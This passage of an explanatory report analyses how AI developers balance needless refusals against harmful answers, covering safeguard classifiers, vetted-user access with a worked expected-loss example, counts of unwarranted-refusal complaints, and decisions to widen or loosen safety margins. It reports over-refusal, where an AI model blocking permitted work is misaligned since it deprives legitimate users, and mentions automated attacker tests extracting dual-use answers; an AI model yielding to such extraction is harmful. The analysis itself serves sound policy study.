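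Anthropic has since improved the trade-off. Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and the newer model was about as robust in Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker. The security company Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to try to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Anthropic still describes the safety margin as wide and expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

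### Access for vetted users

The hardest conflict arises when well-meaning and malicious people send the same request, word for word. A classifier that is given only the text cannot tell the senders apart, but a company can ask users who they are.

Anthropic gives vetted organizations access to the Mythos versions of its models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), it described expanded verification programs for biomedical research and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

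Suppose 20 of 1,000 identical requests are malicious. Answering all 1,000 produces a loss of $1{,}980b$, and refusing them all produces a loss of $980b$. If a vetting program admits 30% of the harmless users and 1% of the malicious ones, answering only the vetted users lowers the expected loss to about $706b$, of which $20b$ comes from harmful answers.

Nearly all the remaining burden falls on the 686 harmless users without verified status. Some will be students, hobbyists or people at small organizations who can't easily prove what they do. Vetting helps them only if the program is easy to join, but making it easier to join will probably let in more malicious users too.

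### Changes after complaints and tests

Users sometimes complain that a new model refuses too much, but it is rarely clear how much their complaints influence the next release. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) counts 35 reports of unwarranted refusals from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in April 2026, more than in any earlier month. The increase followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after that release. The timing doesn't show that complaints led to the new model, and the increase could reflect a growing number of users as much as a stricter model.

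The clearest response to complaints was Anthropic's decision to make hidden safeguards in Fable 5 visible to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's apology, in which it called hiding them the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic had hidden the safeguards because it could then target them narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Visible safeguards are harder to keep robust, so Anthropic warned that users would see more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. It also promised to make its biology and cybersecurity classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests.

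In this case the company accepted a higher over-refusal rate so that users would know what was happening to their requests. That decision would look like a mistake on a curve that plots only harmful answers against needless refusals. In July, before the newer versions appeared, many users thought that Fable 5 itself had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmark showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

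Later that month, Anthropic loosened one rule by letting Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while the model's safeguards still blocked the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's reason was that defenders usually have the source code, whereas attackers more often work from the compiled version. The same rule took effect for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic could make this change without accepting more risk in general because it applied a different threshold to a kind of request with a lower share of malicious senders.

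Anthropic tightened its safeguards in September 2026 for a different reason, the greater capability of its models. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and a temporarily wider one for Opus 5.5 while it worked on false alarms. Sonnet 5.5 became Anthropic's first mid-sized model with cybersecurity safeguards and fallbacks. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic explains that the model's cybersecurity abilities are comparable to those of Opus 5.

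A more capable model can do more damage with a harmful answer, so $h$ rises, which lowers the best threshold for refusing. But its refusals also deprive harmless users of more, so $b$ rises, which raises the threshold. If $h$ and $b$ both doubled, the best threshold would not change. Anthropic's explanations for the wider margins mainly concern the increase in harm. The company gives no figure for how wide the margins are, so outsiders cannot check whether the extra caution is in proportion to the extra danger.
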